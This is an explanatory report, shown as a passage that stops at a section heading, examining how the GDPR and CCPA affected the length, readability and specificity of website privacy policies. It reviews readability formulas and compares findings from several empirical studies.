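# Did GDPR and CCPA make privacy policies longer and harder to read, and will AI transparency notices go the same way?

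## What the GDPR and the CCPA require of a privacy policy, and how reading difficulty is measured

A privacy policy is a public document in which an organisation explains what personal data it collects, why, and with whom it shares the data. The rules for these policies changed when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, and again when the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) took effect on 1 January 2020. Lawmakers in both places wanted people to know more about what happens to their data, but the laws may have made privacy policies longer and harder to read.

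Privacy policies got much longer, and the evidence for that is solid. They also got slightly harder to read.

Lawmakers in the EU, California and elsewhere now require AI companies to publish notices too, from short labels on chatbots to long safety documents. The history of privacy policies may help predict how these notices will change. Understanding what happened to privacy policies, and what may happen to AI notices, first requires knowing what the GDPR and the CCPA demand and what a readability score measures.

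### What the GDPR requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) list what a controller must tell people about the use of their data. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 13 has twelve entries and applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, for instance through a web form. The controller must give its identity and contact details, and the contact details of its data protection officer if it has one. It must state its purposes and legal basis for processing the data, and specify any "legitimate interests" it relies on as that basis. It must also disclose the recipients of the data or their categories, and any transfer outside the EU together with the safeguards. The remaining six entries cover how long the controller will keep the data, the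 person's rights, the right to withdraw consent, the right to complain to a supervisory authority, whether the person has to supply the data, and any automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A policy may have to cover more than twelve items, because the single entry on rights includes six (access, rectification, erasure, restriction, objection and portability). But several entries apply only in some cases, so a shop that sends no data abroad and automates no decisions has less to write. Article 14, which covers data that the controller got from somewhere else, has thirteen entries. It drops the one on whether the person must supply the data and adds two, on the categories of data and on their source.

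Neither article mentions a privacy policy, but websites use one because it is the obvious place to put the required information. Nearly all websites have to provide this information. Hosseini, Utz and colleagues explain in *A Bilingual Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Policies* that web servers typically log visitors' IP addresses, which count as personal data under the GDPR. The law also applies to organisations outside the EU that offer services to people inside it.

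A legal list of this kind is a content duty. The GDPR's list is much longer than the one in the Data Protection Directive, the 1995 EU law it replaced. The Directive's equivalent article required firms to disclose little more than their identity and their purposes for processing data, according to *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024), a study of German firms.

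Article 12 also requires the controller to explain everything on the list in plain language and to make the explanation "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". This is much harder to enforce than the list itself. An official can check a policy against each entry in Article 13, but has no similar way to check whether it is concise. Ganglmair and colleagues centre their study on this difference. They note that the list is objectively verifiable, whereas the GDPR contains no measure of intelligibility, and that the EU's Court of Justice had not clarified how to assess it when they wrote.

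The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities, issued 40 pages of guidelines on transparency. It said firms unsure of their text could try it on user panels or do "readability testing", but, as Ganglmair and colleagues point out, it specified no formula or passing score. It also conceded an "inherent tension" between giving people more information and giving it concisely. Thomas Helbing's *General Requirements for the Information (Article 12 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, describes the same tension within Article 12. The information has to be correct and complete, but readers also have to be able to follow it without excessive effort. Each added detail makes the text harder to follow, and a firm that gets the balance wrong risks a fine.

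### What California requires

Unlike the GDPR, which requires an organisation to have a legal basis before it processes personal data, the CCPA generally lets a business collect data and gives California residents the right to opt out of its sale. Disclosure serves a different purpose under the CCPA, because people cannot opt out of a sale they don't know about. The law covers companies that do business in California and pass one of several thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue.

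The CCPA, as reproduced by Justia, requires an online privacy policy to describe consumers' rights and how to submit a request, and to list categories of personal information. The business must update this information at least once every 12 months. In November 2020 California's voters approved an amendment, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which took effect in 2023. It gave residents a right to correct inaccurate data and a right to limit the use of sensitive data, both of which policies then had to explain. It also changed the opt-out link that businesses must put on their home pages from "Do Not Sell" to "Do Not Sell or Share". Zhao and Shaikh (2026), in *Notices & Disclosures*, quote a finding about privacy policies from the opening of the ballot measure, that "most consumers never have the time to read or understand them".

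Most of the detail is in the regulations under the CCPA. The version in force since 1 January 2026 (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026) requires a "comprehensive description" of a business's practices and lists 30 entries that it must include: ten on what the business collects, sells and discloses, eight on consumers' rights, ten on how to use those rights, and two for the date of the last update and certain reporting data. That is two and a half times as many entries as in the EU's list, but the counts aren't directly comparable because California's entries are narrower. Rights that share one line in Article 13 of the GDPR each get their own. As in the EU, many entries apply only to some businesses.

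California also requires privacy policies to be written in plain language. In a footnote comparing the two regimes, Ganglmair and colleagues wrongly conclude that the CCPA obliges a firm to answer individual requests in an understandable form but not to write a readable policy. Their reading fits the statutory section they cite, which is a list of contents, but another section directs the regulator to make rules so that notices "may be easily understood by the average consumer", as the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) recounted when it proposed revised regulations. The first set of regulations already contained such a rule. Section 999.308 of the California Attorney General's *Final Text of Proposed Regulations* required a privacy policy to be "easy to read and understandable to consumers", in plain language and without technical or legal jargon. Those regulations took effect on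 14 August 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Approves Final CCPA Regulations* (2020), about six weeks after the statute became enforceable. The current regulations keep the rule in section 7003, and section 7011 applies it to privacy policies by name.

Both regimes pair a content duty with a plain-language duty, so any difference in how policies responded to the two laws must have some other cause. In California, as in Europe, the plain-language duty is much less specific than the content duty. During the drafting of the 2020 regulations, someone asked the Attorney General to clarify what "easy to read" meant. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2020), the Attorney General replied that the text was already clear enough.

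The current regulations require a business to avoid legal jargon, but they also require it to describe the categories of data it collects in "the specific terms" of the Civil Code, which include phrases like "Internet or other electronic network activity information".

How well firms comply is uncertain. In *Comments of Consumer Reports*, Schwartz and Brookman (2026) write that many businesses appear to fall short, above all on readability, though they call this evidence anecdotal and the standard subjective. They were responding to a consultation on possible rule changes that the agency, now called CalPrivacy, held from 20 April to 20 May 2026 (CalPrivacy, *Notices and disclosures*). In November 2026, Zhao and Shaikh, who work for the agency, recommended to its board that every privacy policy begin with a short notice covering the business's data practices and giving easy access to the forms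 people use to exercise their rights. They also recommended that businesses publish their earlier policies. None of their recommendations sets a reading score.

### The Flesch formulas

Without an official yardstick, researchers who want to compare thousands of policies need something a computer can count. The most common choice is Flesch Reading Ease, a formula from 1948 that some US regulators also use for insurance contracts. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, gives it as:

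$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015\,L - 84.6\,S$$

Here $L$ is the average length of a sentence in words, and $S$ is the average number of syllables in a word. Higher means easier. A score above 60 counts as plain English, and a score below 30 suits university graduates. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level uses the same two ingredients with different weights and expresses the result as years of US schooling, so here higher means harder:

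$$\text{Grade level} = 0.39\,L + 11.8\,S - 15.59$$

Take a passage of 100 words in 4 sentences, with 170 syllables. That is 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word. Its Reading Ease is 206.835 − 25.375 − 143.82, or 37.6, and its grade level is 9.75 + 20.06 − 15.59, or 14.2, which corresponds to the second year of college. This is roughly where the average privacy policy stood in 2001, when the mean in Wagner's collection was 37. (By 2021 it was 31.)

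Splitting the passage into 8 sentences without changing any words lowers the average sentence length to 12.5 words, raises Reading Ease to 50.3, and lowers the grade level to 9.3, the start of high school. Shorter sentences probably do help, but four extra full stops are unlikely to make the passage five grade levels easier to read.

Adding one word to the average sentence lowers Reading Ease by about one point, so adding six would lower a policy's score by about as much as the six-point drop between 2001 and 2021. Adding one syllable to every ten words lowers it by 8.5 points. Reading Ease therefore depends mostly on word length, while the grade level gives relatively more weight to sentence length, and a revision can improve one score while worsening the other. For example, if an editor revises the original passage to use shorter words, averaging 1.6 syllables, but longer sentences, averaging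 30 words, Reading Ease improves from 37.6 to 41.0 and the grade level worsens from 14.2 to 15.0.

Two indices can disagree about real policies too. Ganglmair and colleagues scored German policies with a German version of Flesch's Reading Ease and with the Swedish läsbarhetsindex. After the GDPR, one index showed a slight decline in readability and the other a slight improvement. The researchers had chosen the Swedish index after an experiment in which people judged, about 4,000 times, which of two short snippets from privacy policies was easier to read. Of the indices the researchers tried, it matched those judgments best, ahead of Flesch's more familiar formula.

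Scores also vary with the software, because programs differ in how they split sentences and count syllables. Wagner found that the differences between open-source versions can change a score significantly. Her average score for 2018 was 32.2, while another team's was 39.8, and she suspects that the software explains part of the gap. The other team also had a much broader sample of websites. The gap is larger than the whole change in her collection over twenty years. A trend that one researcher measures with one program can still be informative, but the difference between one study's score from before a law and another's from after it can't be assumed to be the law's effect.

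### What a reading score leaves out

The evidence on privacy policies is easy to misread unless one distinguishes a policy's length, the difficulty of its sentences, the vagueness of its statements, and whether anyone reads or understands it. A law can change any of these without changing the others.

The Flesch formulas don't measure a text's total length, because they work on averages. A policy pasted twice into the same file would get the same score, though the reader would have twice as much to read. Researchers therefore measure length separately by counting words, which matters because most readers lack time. Schwartz and Brookman cite an estimate from Carnegie Mellon University, now more than 15 years old, that the average internet user would need 244 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited. That is ten minutes for each of 1,462 policies.

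The formulas are meant to measure sentence difficulty, but they capture only part of it. Shuffling the words inside a sentence doesn't change its score. The formulas also don't account for layout, although Wagner cites research in which presenting a policy as a table significantly improved comprehension. Some programs may even penalise good layout by counting a bulleted list without full stops as one very long sentence. Nor do the formulas account for legal meanings. "Sell" has one syllable, so it scores as the easiest kind of word under Flesch, but under the CCPA it covers handing over data "for monetary or other valuable consideration", so a company can sell data without receiving any money. A reader who knows only the everyday meaning may well misunderstand the policy.

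A vague sentence can score as easier to read than a specific one. The invented sentence "We may share your data with partners as needed" has a Reading Ease of 84.9 and a grade level below 4, but it commits the company to almost nothing. Another invented sentence, "We sell your location history to three advertising companies each week", gives readers something they could act on, yet it scores 41.9, at about grade 10. Schwartz and Brookman cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "transparency paradox", which holds that the simpler a privacy policy becomes, the less accurate it is likely to be. Because readability scores don't detect vagueness, researchers have to look for it separately. Wagner counts "obfuscating" words such as "mainly" and "significant", which is a crude but direct measure. California's regulators have run into the problem too. Zhao and Shaikh want guidance telling businesses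 that "as long as necessary" is not an adequate statement of how long they keep data.

Counting syllables cannot show whether people read or understand a policy. To find that out, researchers need to observe what people open and test what they remember or can explain. Schwartz and Brookman note that the vast majority of consumers do not read privacy policies, and they doubt that better drafting would help them much. They see more value for expert readers such as regulators, journalists and advocates, who can hold a company to what it has written. For these readers, a long and detailed policy may be an improvement even if its Flesch score is poor.

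In a sample of tens of thousands of policies, even a trivial change can be statistically significant, so this report often uses Cohen's d, which measures the size of a change. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the data are. If Reading Ease scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the average falls by 2, d is 0.2, which counts as small.

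## Privacy policies before and after the GDPR

Half of the most popular websites in the EU updated their privacy policies in the weeks before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. Sites that changed their policies added text. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) tracked the 500 most visited sites in each of the 28 member states, 6,759 sites in all, about once a month during 2018. They collected policies in 24 languages and took older versions from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages.

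Other large studies found growth too. Their figures differ a lot, mostly because the researchers looked at different firms over different periods.

### How much longer policies became

In Degeling and colleagues' sample, the mean length of a privacy policy rose from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018 and 3,603 at the end of May 2018, an overall increase of 68%. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) incorrectly calls these figures medians and treats the March 2018 figure as post-GDPR, although the GDPR took effect two months later. Wagner quotes the first and last figures correctly.

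Most of that growth came before March 2018, but that part is less certain. The 2016 figure comes from archived pages, which were available for only about 2,200 policies in an average month, while the 2018 figures come from the researchers' own visits to live sites. Some of the 42% rise between March 2016 and March 2018 may therefore reflect a different mix of sites. The 18% rise between March and the end of May 2018 is based only on live visits, so it better shows what firms did as the deadline arrived.

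*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018; final version 2020) compared the last stable version of each policy from before the law with the most recent one the researchers could find, up to May 2019. The study covered 6,278 English-language policies, with 3,084 from sites popular in EU countries and 3,592 from a worldwide list, including 398 on both lists. The average EU policy grew 35%, from 1,936 words to 2,621, and the average policy on the worldwide list grew 25%, from 1,709 to 2,140.

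The largest increase appears among German firms. Ganglmair and colleagues followed 75,683 of them from 2014 to mid-2021 and collected 585,329 policies. Among the firms with known staff numbers, 62% have fewer than ten employees. The researchers compared each firm's policies before and after the GDPR and reported that the policies became 50–70% longer. To measure required content, they used software to find paragraphs with terms from Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, then gave more weight to topics typical of those paragraphs. By this measure, required content rose by almost 80%, a figure they kept in their September 2024 revision.

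Both figures are too low. They come from regressions on the logarithm of the word count, and the researchers read the coefficients as percentages. That works for small changes, since a coefficient of 0.05 means growth of about 5%. But the coefficient for total words is 0.7078, and

$$e^{0.7078} \approx 2.03$$

so a typical firm's policy roughly doubled in length. The coefficient for required content is 0.7775, which means an increase of about 118%. The corrected numbers also fit the researchers' own charts better. They describe the raw averages as showing that policies more than doubled in length and that disclosure more than tripled.

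A doubling is much more than Degeling and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. The most visited sites in Europe already had long policies, and an increase of 18% in about ten weeks is a lot of new text for them. The German firms started with much less. In early 2014 their average policy had about 500 words, not counting very common words such as "and", which the software had removed. A small firm with a few paragraphs on its website could easily double them by working through the list in Article 13. The firms whose earlier policies had disclosed least did add the most, which is what one would expect if the law was responsible. (It is also what one would expect from chance, to some extent, because unusually short texts tend to move towards the average whatever the cause.)

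### How much of the growth the GDPR caused

Privacy policies were growing long before 2018. Wagner's collection has 56,416 distinct English texts from 2,181 mostly popular sites. Their average length was 1,146 words in 2000, 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. It nearly doubled between 2000 and 2011, before the GDPR had been proposed, and nearly doubled again in the next ten years.

Amos and colleagues covered many more sites, 108,499 in their main analysis, including less popular ones. They took up to two snapshots of each site a year and reported medians, which a few very long policies can't distort. The median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019, an increase of 74%, though they call it a doubling. Growth was gradual for most of the period and sharper after the GDPR.

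Wagner's averages allow a rough estimate of how long policies would have become without the new laws. From 2000 to 2011, the average policy grew by about 92 words, or 5.9%, a year. By 2021 it would have reached about 3,080 words if it had kept adding 92 words a year, or about 3,840 if it had kept growing by 5.9%. The actual average was 4,191, between 350 and 1,100 words longer. This excess is between a sixth and a little over half of all the growth since 2011, and the CCPA accounts for part of it. The range is wide because there is no good way to decide whether growth would have continued by a fixed number of words or a fixed percentage.

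Legal requirements influenced the old trend too. Amos and colleagues recount that a California law has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy since 2004, and that it quickly became the standard for the whole United States. Companies also had more data practices to describe, which takes more words whatever the law requires. Wagner found that policies covered more kinds of data practice each year, and that a growing share of them described collecting users' locations.

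The evidence that the GDPR lengthened privacy policies is much stronger over short periods. Ordinary growth of about 6% a year would have lengthened policies by a little over 1% between March and the end of May 2018, but Degeling and colleagues measured 18%. The German estimate is also short-term, although the data cover seven years. The regression includes a separate term for each calendar year, so the estimated effect comes almost entirely from comparing policies before and after 25 May within 2018. Ganglmair and colleagues found no jump in 2016, when the EU adopted the law but gave firms two years to prepare. They found a rise of about 25% in the run-up to the deadline, then a large jump at the deadline. It is hard to think of another reason for tens of thousands of German firms to rewrite their policies in the same few weeks.

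A comparison with firms that the GDPR didn't affect would show how much the law changed privacy policies, but such firms are hard to find because it applies to nearly every website that serves people in the EU. Linden and colleagues' worldwide list comes closest. If the law hadn't affected the sites on that list, it would explain only the gap between 35% and 25%. But many of those sites serve Europeans, and some are on both lists, so the gap probably understates the law's effect.

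Wagner also compared sites whose policies mention the GDPR at some point with sites whose policies never do. Between March and June 2018, policies in the first group grew by 928 words on average, and those in the second by 159. The difference of 769 words would measure the law's effect only if the second group were a valid control group.

She sorted the policies by whether they named the GDPR, but naming it was itself a response to the law. Suppose the GDPR led half of all firms to rewrite their policies and the other half ignored it. The firms that rewrote would mostly name the law and add a lot of text, and the others would do neither. The comparison would then measure the gap between firms that responded and firms that didn't, although the law applied to both. A long policy is also more likely to contain any given phrase, including "GDPR".

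Amos and colleagues made a similar comparison with the same weakness. They searched policies for 20 phrases associated with the GDPR that had been rare in 2015. In the first half of 2018, policies with at least one of these phrases gained 136 lines on average, and policies without any gained 15. The median policy with a GDPR phrase gained only 20 lines, so very large rewrites raised that group's average. More than half of the policies without a GDPR phrase gained no lines.

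These comparisons still show that much of the growth in 2018 came from firms that were writing about the GDPR. If policies had grown for unrelated reasons, there would be no particular reason for the new text to appear alongside the law's vocabulary. However, the comparisons can't establish how many words the law added to the average policy.

Across all of Wagner's policies, the increase in length between March and June 2018 has a Cohen's d of only 0.18, partly because the lengths of privacy policies vary so widely. In the EU sample of Linden and colleagues, the average policy grew by 685 words, or about a third, but the standard deviation was about 2,000 words before the law and 2,600 after it. That gives a d of about 0.3, which is still a fairly small effect. The low d means that the GDPR did little to change which sites have long policies and which have short ones, but it is a poor guide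 to how much extra text a visitor to a given site would face.

### Whether policies became harder to read

All of these studies found that policies got longer, in English and in German, whether the researchers used means or medians. Their results differ on whether policies became harder or easier to read.

*Law in Books and Law in Action* (Becher and Benoliel, 2020) reports the most favourable result. About half a year after the GDPR took effect, Becher and Benoliel scored the readability of more than 200 policies from the most popular English-language websites in the UK and Ireland. According to Becher's summary in The Conversation, *Should online users be bound by their privacy agreements*, the average policy required almost 13 years of education, and about 97% were harder than the eighth-grade level usually recommended for consumer texts. On the 24 sites for which they also had a pre-GDPR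 version, the new policies were "only slightly more readable". This is a very small sample of well-known sites, though later papers cite it as evidence of improvement.

The table compares this result with the others. SMOG is another grade-level formula, based on the number of words with three or more syllables. Linden and colleagues didn't compute a readability score, so the table lists sentence length for their study.

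| Study | Measure | Period | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amos and colleagues | Flesch-Kincaid grade level, median | 2000 to 2019 | 11.9 to 13.2 | Harder |
| Wagner | SMOG grade level | March 2018 to June 2020 | Up 0.20 | Harder |
| Linden and colleagues, EU list | Words per sentence | Before and after the GDPR | 53.2 to 50.5 | Easier |
| Linden and colleagues, worldwide list | Words per sentence | Before and after the GDPR | 42.5 to 43.8 | Harder |
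| Ganglmair and colleagues | German Flesch Reading Ease | Before and after the GDPR | Down 4% | Harder |
| Ganglmair and colleagues | Swedish läsbarhetsindex | Before and after the GDPR | Down 0.4% | Easier |
| Becher and Benoliel | Flesch formulas, 24 sites | Before and after the GDPR | Slight improvement | Easier |

The slow decline in readability over two decades is fairly believable. Amos and colleagues found a rise of 1.3 grade levels between 2000 and 2019, and Wagner's Flesch scores fell over a similar period. Both took some care with the software. Amos and colleagues removed headings, tables and lists before scoring. Wagner tested six programs on texts with known scores, and Amos and colleagues used one of the two most accurate. Those two also ranked 1,500 privacy policies in nearly the same order, while the other programs' rankings often differed.

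The changes around the GDPR are tiny. Wagner's rise of 0.20 on the SMOG scale amounts to about two extra months of schooling, with an effect size of 0.09, over a period that also includes the CCPA. In her data, the average sentence had been growing by about 0.2 words a year, and it grew by 0.7 between October 2017 and September 2018. Linden and colleagues considered the changes they found in sentence length too small to matter, and found no change in the share of passive sentences. They counted an average of 42 to 53 words per sentence, while Wagner counted about 27. English-language policies from popular sites can't differ that much, so at least part of the gap must come from how the programs decide where a sentence ends. A measurement error of that size could easily hide a change of one or two words.

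In Germany the two indices disagree because they respond to different things. After the GDPR, words became 0.8% longer and sentences 1% shorter. The German version of the Flesch formula is

$$\text{German Reading Ease} = 180 - L - 58.5\,S$$

with $L$ and $S$ as in the English version. Like that version, it depends mostly on word length. The läsbarhetsindex, where higher means harder, adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with at least seven syllables. Slightly longer words don't affect it unless they reach seven syllables. (The German name of the GDPR, *Datenschutzgrundverordnung*, has exactly seven.)

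The 4% fall in the Flesch score is about 1.4 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation, while the improvement on the läsbarhetsindex is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. German policies therefore became a little harder to read by the Flesch score but hardly changed by the läsbarhetsindex. The läsbarhetsindex result has somewhat better support, because that index agreed best with people's judgements of real policy text. Yet in a later chapter summarising the project, Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato write that the GDPR on average led to less readable policies, which fits only the Flesch result.

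A count of vague words can make a policy seem harder to read when it has only become longer. The median policy in Wagner's collection had 227 vague words in March 2018 and 304 in June 2020, an increase of a third. Most of this increase came from policies having more sentences, since the share of sentences with at least one vague word only continued its earlier slow rise. Over the longer run, though, policies did become vaguer. By 2021, 72% of sentences contained vague words, and Amos and colleagues found that the phrases "may include" and "may collect" had spread to many more policies.

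Privacy policies grew by large and consistent amounts, with a sharp jump around the time of the GDPR, which supports the claim that the regulation made them longer. The evidence that it made their sentences harder to read is weaker, because the changes are so small that the choice of readability formula can reverse them. Reading a whole policy clearly takes more effort than it used to. Wagner estimates that, at 250 words a minute, the average policy took 17 minutes to read in 2021. The policies of the ten most popular sites took 23 minutes on average, and Microsoft's, the longest, took 152. Someone who read the policy of every website they visited would have needed 190 hours in 2008 and more than 400 in 2021, or over an hour a day. Hardly anyone does this, so the estimate is best understood as a measure of how much text firms put in front of people. It may be too low, since 250 words a minute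 is fast for a legal document.

### What improved

Degeling and colleagues found that the share of popular EU websites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% in January 2018 to 84.5% after the GDPR deadline. The gains were largest where policies had been less common. Among popular sites with Latvian addresses, for example, the share rose from 47% to 74%.

The new text also covered subjects that policies had often left out. Linden and colleagues measured this with Polisis, a machine-learning system that labels each passage of a policy by topic. The labels are reasonably reliable for this purpose. In a test on 15 policies, Polisis's answers differed from those of legal experts on 10% of the questions, and the experts differed from each other on 7%. In the EU sample, coverage of how long a company keeps data improved by 52%, and coverage of people's rights to see, correct or delete their data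 improved by 21%. In the worldwide sample, coverage of these topics improved by 31% and 13%. Coverage barely changed for topics that nearly all policies already included, such as what the company itself collects.

Linden and colleagues then turned the UK data protection regulator's checklist into seven tests. On the average test, 15.1% of EU policies went from failing to passing, but 10.3% went from passing to failing. OnlyFans, for instance, dropped its promise to notify users of important changes to its policy. After the GDPR, about 59% of EU policies passed the average test. Compliance was still incomplete in 2021, when only 67% of the policies in Wagner's collection explained people's rights to access, edit or delete their data, though her software probably missed some that did.

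It is less clear whether policies became more specific. On average across eight questions, such as whether a policy names the types of data that a company shares, 25.2% of EU policies became more specific and 22.7% became less so. The worldwide figures were 19.4% and 17.8%. These are small net gains, and Linden and colleagues didn't check the specificity scores against experts as they had the others. The method may also be too harsh. For most of the questions, the score is the share of relevant passages that give a specific answer, so a company can lower its score by adding a vague passage without removing anything. For example, the score for hrc.org fell when the website told readers for the first time that it might share personal information in an organisational restructuring, because it didn't name the types of information.

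The evidence on presentation comes from Linden and colleagues, who showed 470 people 20 screenshots each of policies from before and after the GDPR and asked them to rate how the pages looked without reading the text. For EU policies, the share of ratings agreeing that a page was attractive rose from 47.7% to 51.1% (p = 0.039), and the share agreeing that it looked clean and simple rose from 59.2% to 62.5% (p = 0.040). Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on the same policies, and neither result would be significant with the same correction. There is stronger evidence in the comparison with worldwide policies, which participants rated about the same as EU policies before the GDPR but lower on all three questions afterwards. European sites probably did tidy up their pages a little, but the study didn't test whether people understood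 them better.

Wagner's data series and that of Ganglmair and colleagues both end in 2021. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025) examines Switzerland, which brought its privacy law into line with the GDPR in September 2023. It compares tens of thousands of website policies in four languages from shortly before and after the change, and checks them on seven aspects of compliance. It also examines the generators that produce ready-made policies for website owners. If many small firms take their text from the same generator rather than writing their own, one revision by its maker could lengthen all of their policies at once.

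## Privacy policies before and after the CCPA

The CCPA changed privacy policies less than the GDPR had, and more slowly. Between December 2019 and June 2020, the average policy in Wagner's collection grew longer, with an effect size of 0.08, less than half the 0.18 she measured around the GDPR. She doesn't give the increase in words, but her other figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 2,700 to 4,100 words. That would make the increase 200 to 330 words, or 5–9% of an average policy, compared with about 3% in a normal half-year.

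The growth came from policies that added a mention of the CCPA. These gained 1,104 words on average (d = 0.27), while the others became 164 words shorter, a change that Wagner doesn't count as statistically significant. As with the GDPR, sorting policies by whether they name the law exaggerates its effect. Wagner also found that terms from the GDPR, such as "erasure" and "data portability", became more common in early 2020, so some of the new text may have come from companies using the occasion to catch up on European requirements.

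The policies that mention the CCPA also lost 1.7 points of Flesch Reading Ease (d = 0.21), which took their average below 30, into the range for university graduates. Two extra syllables per hundred words are enough to cause a drop that size, and they could come from the law's own vocabulary. "Categories of personal information" has 12 syllables, about five more than four average words from a privacy policy, so using it once every 250 words would lower the score by 1.7 points.

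### Early and late responses

Hosseini and colleagues write that websites widely implemented the CCPA only after its amendment, the CPRA, took effect in January 2023, not when the CCPA became enforceable in July 2020. This seems to contradict Wagner's conclusion. They started with a list of the 100,000 most popular domains and downloaded policies 15 times between December 2019 and July 2020, and again in early 2021 and early 2023. They used a server in California so that sites would treat them as Californian visitors. For comparisons over time, they kept only the domains that appeared throughout, 1,946 with English policies and 42 with German ones.

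Their software split each policy into passages, each on a single subtopic. They did the same with Wagner's collection and with the one Degeling and colleagues had gathered around the time the GDPR took effect. The averages below are calculated from their totals.

| Policies | Period | Passages per policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, GDPR collection | 18 to 25 May 2018 | 34.4 to 38.4 | +11% |
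| German, GDPR collection | 18 to 25 May 2018 | 23.2 to 40.3 | +73% |
| English, Wagner's collection | December 2019 to July 2020 | 31.1 to 33.9 | +9% |
| English, CCPA collection | December 2019 to July 2020 | 25.8 to 26.4 | +2% |
| German, CCPA collection | December 2019 to July 2020 | 34.7 to 33.9 | −2% |

English policies grew more in one week of May 2018 than in more than seven months around the CCPA. The gap between 9% and 2% probably reflects the choice of sites, because Wagner's list has a larger share of the very largest sites, which are the most likely to meet the CCPA's thresholds.

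Hosseini and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on wording, measuring how much more common phrases became after each law. "Data portability" became about 12 times as common after the GDPR (a score of 3.60, where each point is a doubling). "Opt out of sale" became about 27% more common after the CCPA (a score of 0.34).

However, they took the start of enforcement on 1 July 2020 as the dividing line, although the law had been in effect since 1 January. Of the 13 downloads in their "before" group, 12 date from after the law took effect. Anything a company added between January and June 2020, which is most of the period Wagner measured, therefore counts as old text. Their results for Wagner's own collection show how much this matters. By their method, "California resident" became only about 6% more common there, yet Wagner found that the share of policies addressing Californians rose from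 34% to 54%. (They describe their figure of 14 for the same phrase in their own collection as comparable to Wagner's 20-point rise. But theirs is a relative increase of 14%, and going from 34% to 54% is a relative increase of almost 60%.)

Both findings can be true, because some large sites wrote long passages about California in the first half of 2020 while many others wrote little or nothing, so the average barely moved. There is good evidence that part of the response came late. In February 2021, phrases about the right to opt out were no more common in the new collection than in the first half of 2020. By early 2023 they were 56% more common, and phrases about the CPRA's new right to correct data had more than tripled. One likely reason for the delay is that California's detailed regulations came only in August 2020.

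The late response added little, if anything, to the growth of policies. Between July 2020 and January 2023, the number of passages per English policy rose by 18%, compared with the 15% expected from the earlier trend of about 6% a year.

Hosseini and colleagues found no sign that German-language policies changed in response to the CCPA. With only 42 domains, they could easily have missed a small effect, but there is little reason to expect one, since few Californians read a company's German policy. Companies outside the United States did respond in English. In early 2023, the researchers found "Do Not Sell" links or statements from 153 such companies in 35 countries, including 17 companies in Germany.

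### Vague and varied wording

The CCPA is in places more specific than the GDPR about what a privacy policy must contain, which might have led to more specific policies. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting the Fog*, read the policies of 95 of the 100 most popular websites in the United States in February 2021, leaving out five adult sites. Some sites shared a policy, so there were 86 different texts.

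California's regulations required a company to name, for each category of personal information, the kinds of third parties that receive it. Of the 82 policies that described sharing, only 20 did so. The others gave examples, listed the information and the recipients without connecting them, or referred only to "personal information" in general.

Companies also disagreed about what it means to sell data. In 47 of the 86 policies, the company said it sold no personal information, but 34 of those 47 also described sharing data with advertisers or for advertising. Other companies with apparently similar practices said their sharing might count as a sale under the CCPA. Only three said they sold data without qualifying the word "sell." Some of these differences may reflect different practices, but nobody can check that from the text alone.

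Chen and colleagues then tested whether people understood such passages. They recruited 364 Californians online, gave each three excerpts from one of nine policies, and asked what the company could or had to do. Three of the researchers, experts in privacy law and practice, agreed on the correct answers beforehand. About 81% of participants correctly answered that the company could share their purchase history with a payment provider, but only 64% correctly answered that it could share their ethnicity, inferred from those purchases. Only 35% knew that a company must pass a deletion request on to marketing firms that work for it as service providers.

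The hardest question was about opting out. Participants whose excerpt described some sharing or advertising as a possible sale had to say whether the company could still give their name and address to an advertising firm, without receiving revenue, after they opted out. The experts thought it probably could. Between 31% and 39% of participants agreed, and many of the rest assumed that the opt-out covered all sharing. Calling that a mistake is a little harsh, because the answer depends on what counts as "valuable consideration", which is unclear to lawyers too. Still, people who overestimate what an opt-out does have less protection than they think. The general public would probably do worse, because 74% of the participants had a college degree, compared with 35% of Californians.

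The study shows that privacy policies were unclear even though the CCPA sets out in detail what they must contain. It did not compare them with policies from before the law, so it can't show that the CCPA made them vaguer.

*Forms of Disclosure* (Diamantis, Bin Musa and colleagues, 2023) studied data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Brokers must register with California, so they presumably know about the CCPA. The register listed 468 brokers in November 2022, and the researchers found 326 policies that mentioned the CCPA or California. They labelled 100 by hand and trained software to find the required disclosures in the rest.

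Each of the four disclosures that could be measured reliably enough appeared in about 95–99% of the brokers' policies, partly because the sample included only policies that mention the law. The disclosures were long. A company can state when it last updated its policy in one line, but the passages on this averaged 220 words. It needs to list only two contact methods for people who want to use their rights, but the median passage on this had 240 words. The average reading level ranged from 11 to 17 years of education, depending on the disclosure.

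The word counts are probably too high, because the software split the policies into passages automatically and often included unrelated sentences. The finding about variety is more reliable. Even on a topic as simple as contact methods, companies mixed different kinds of content in different proportions. Diamantis and colleagues attribute this variety to the lack of a prescribed format, since California specifies what a policy must contain but provides no form to fill in.

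### Sections for single states

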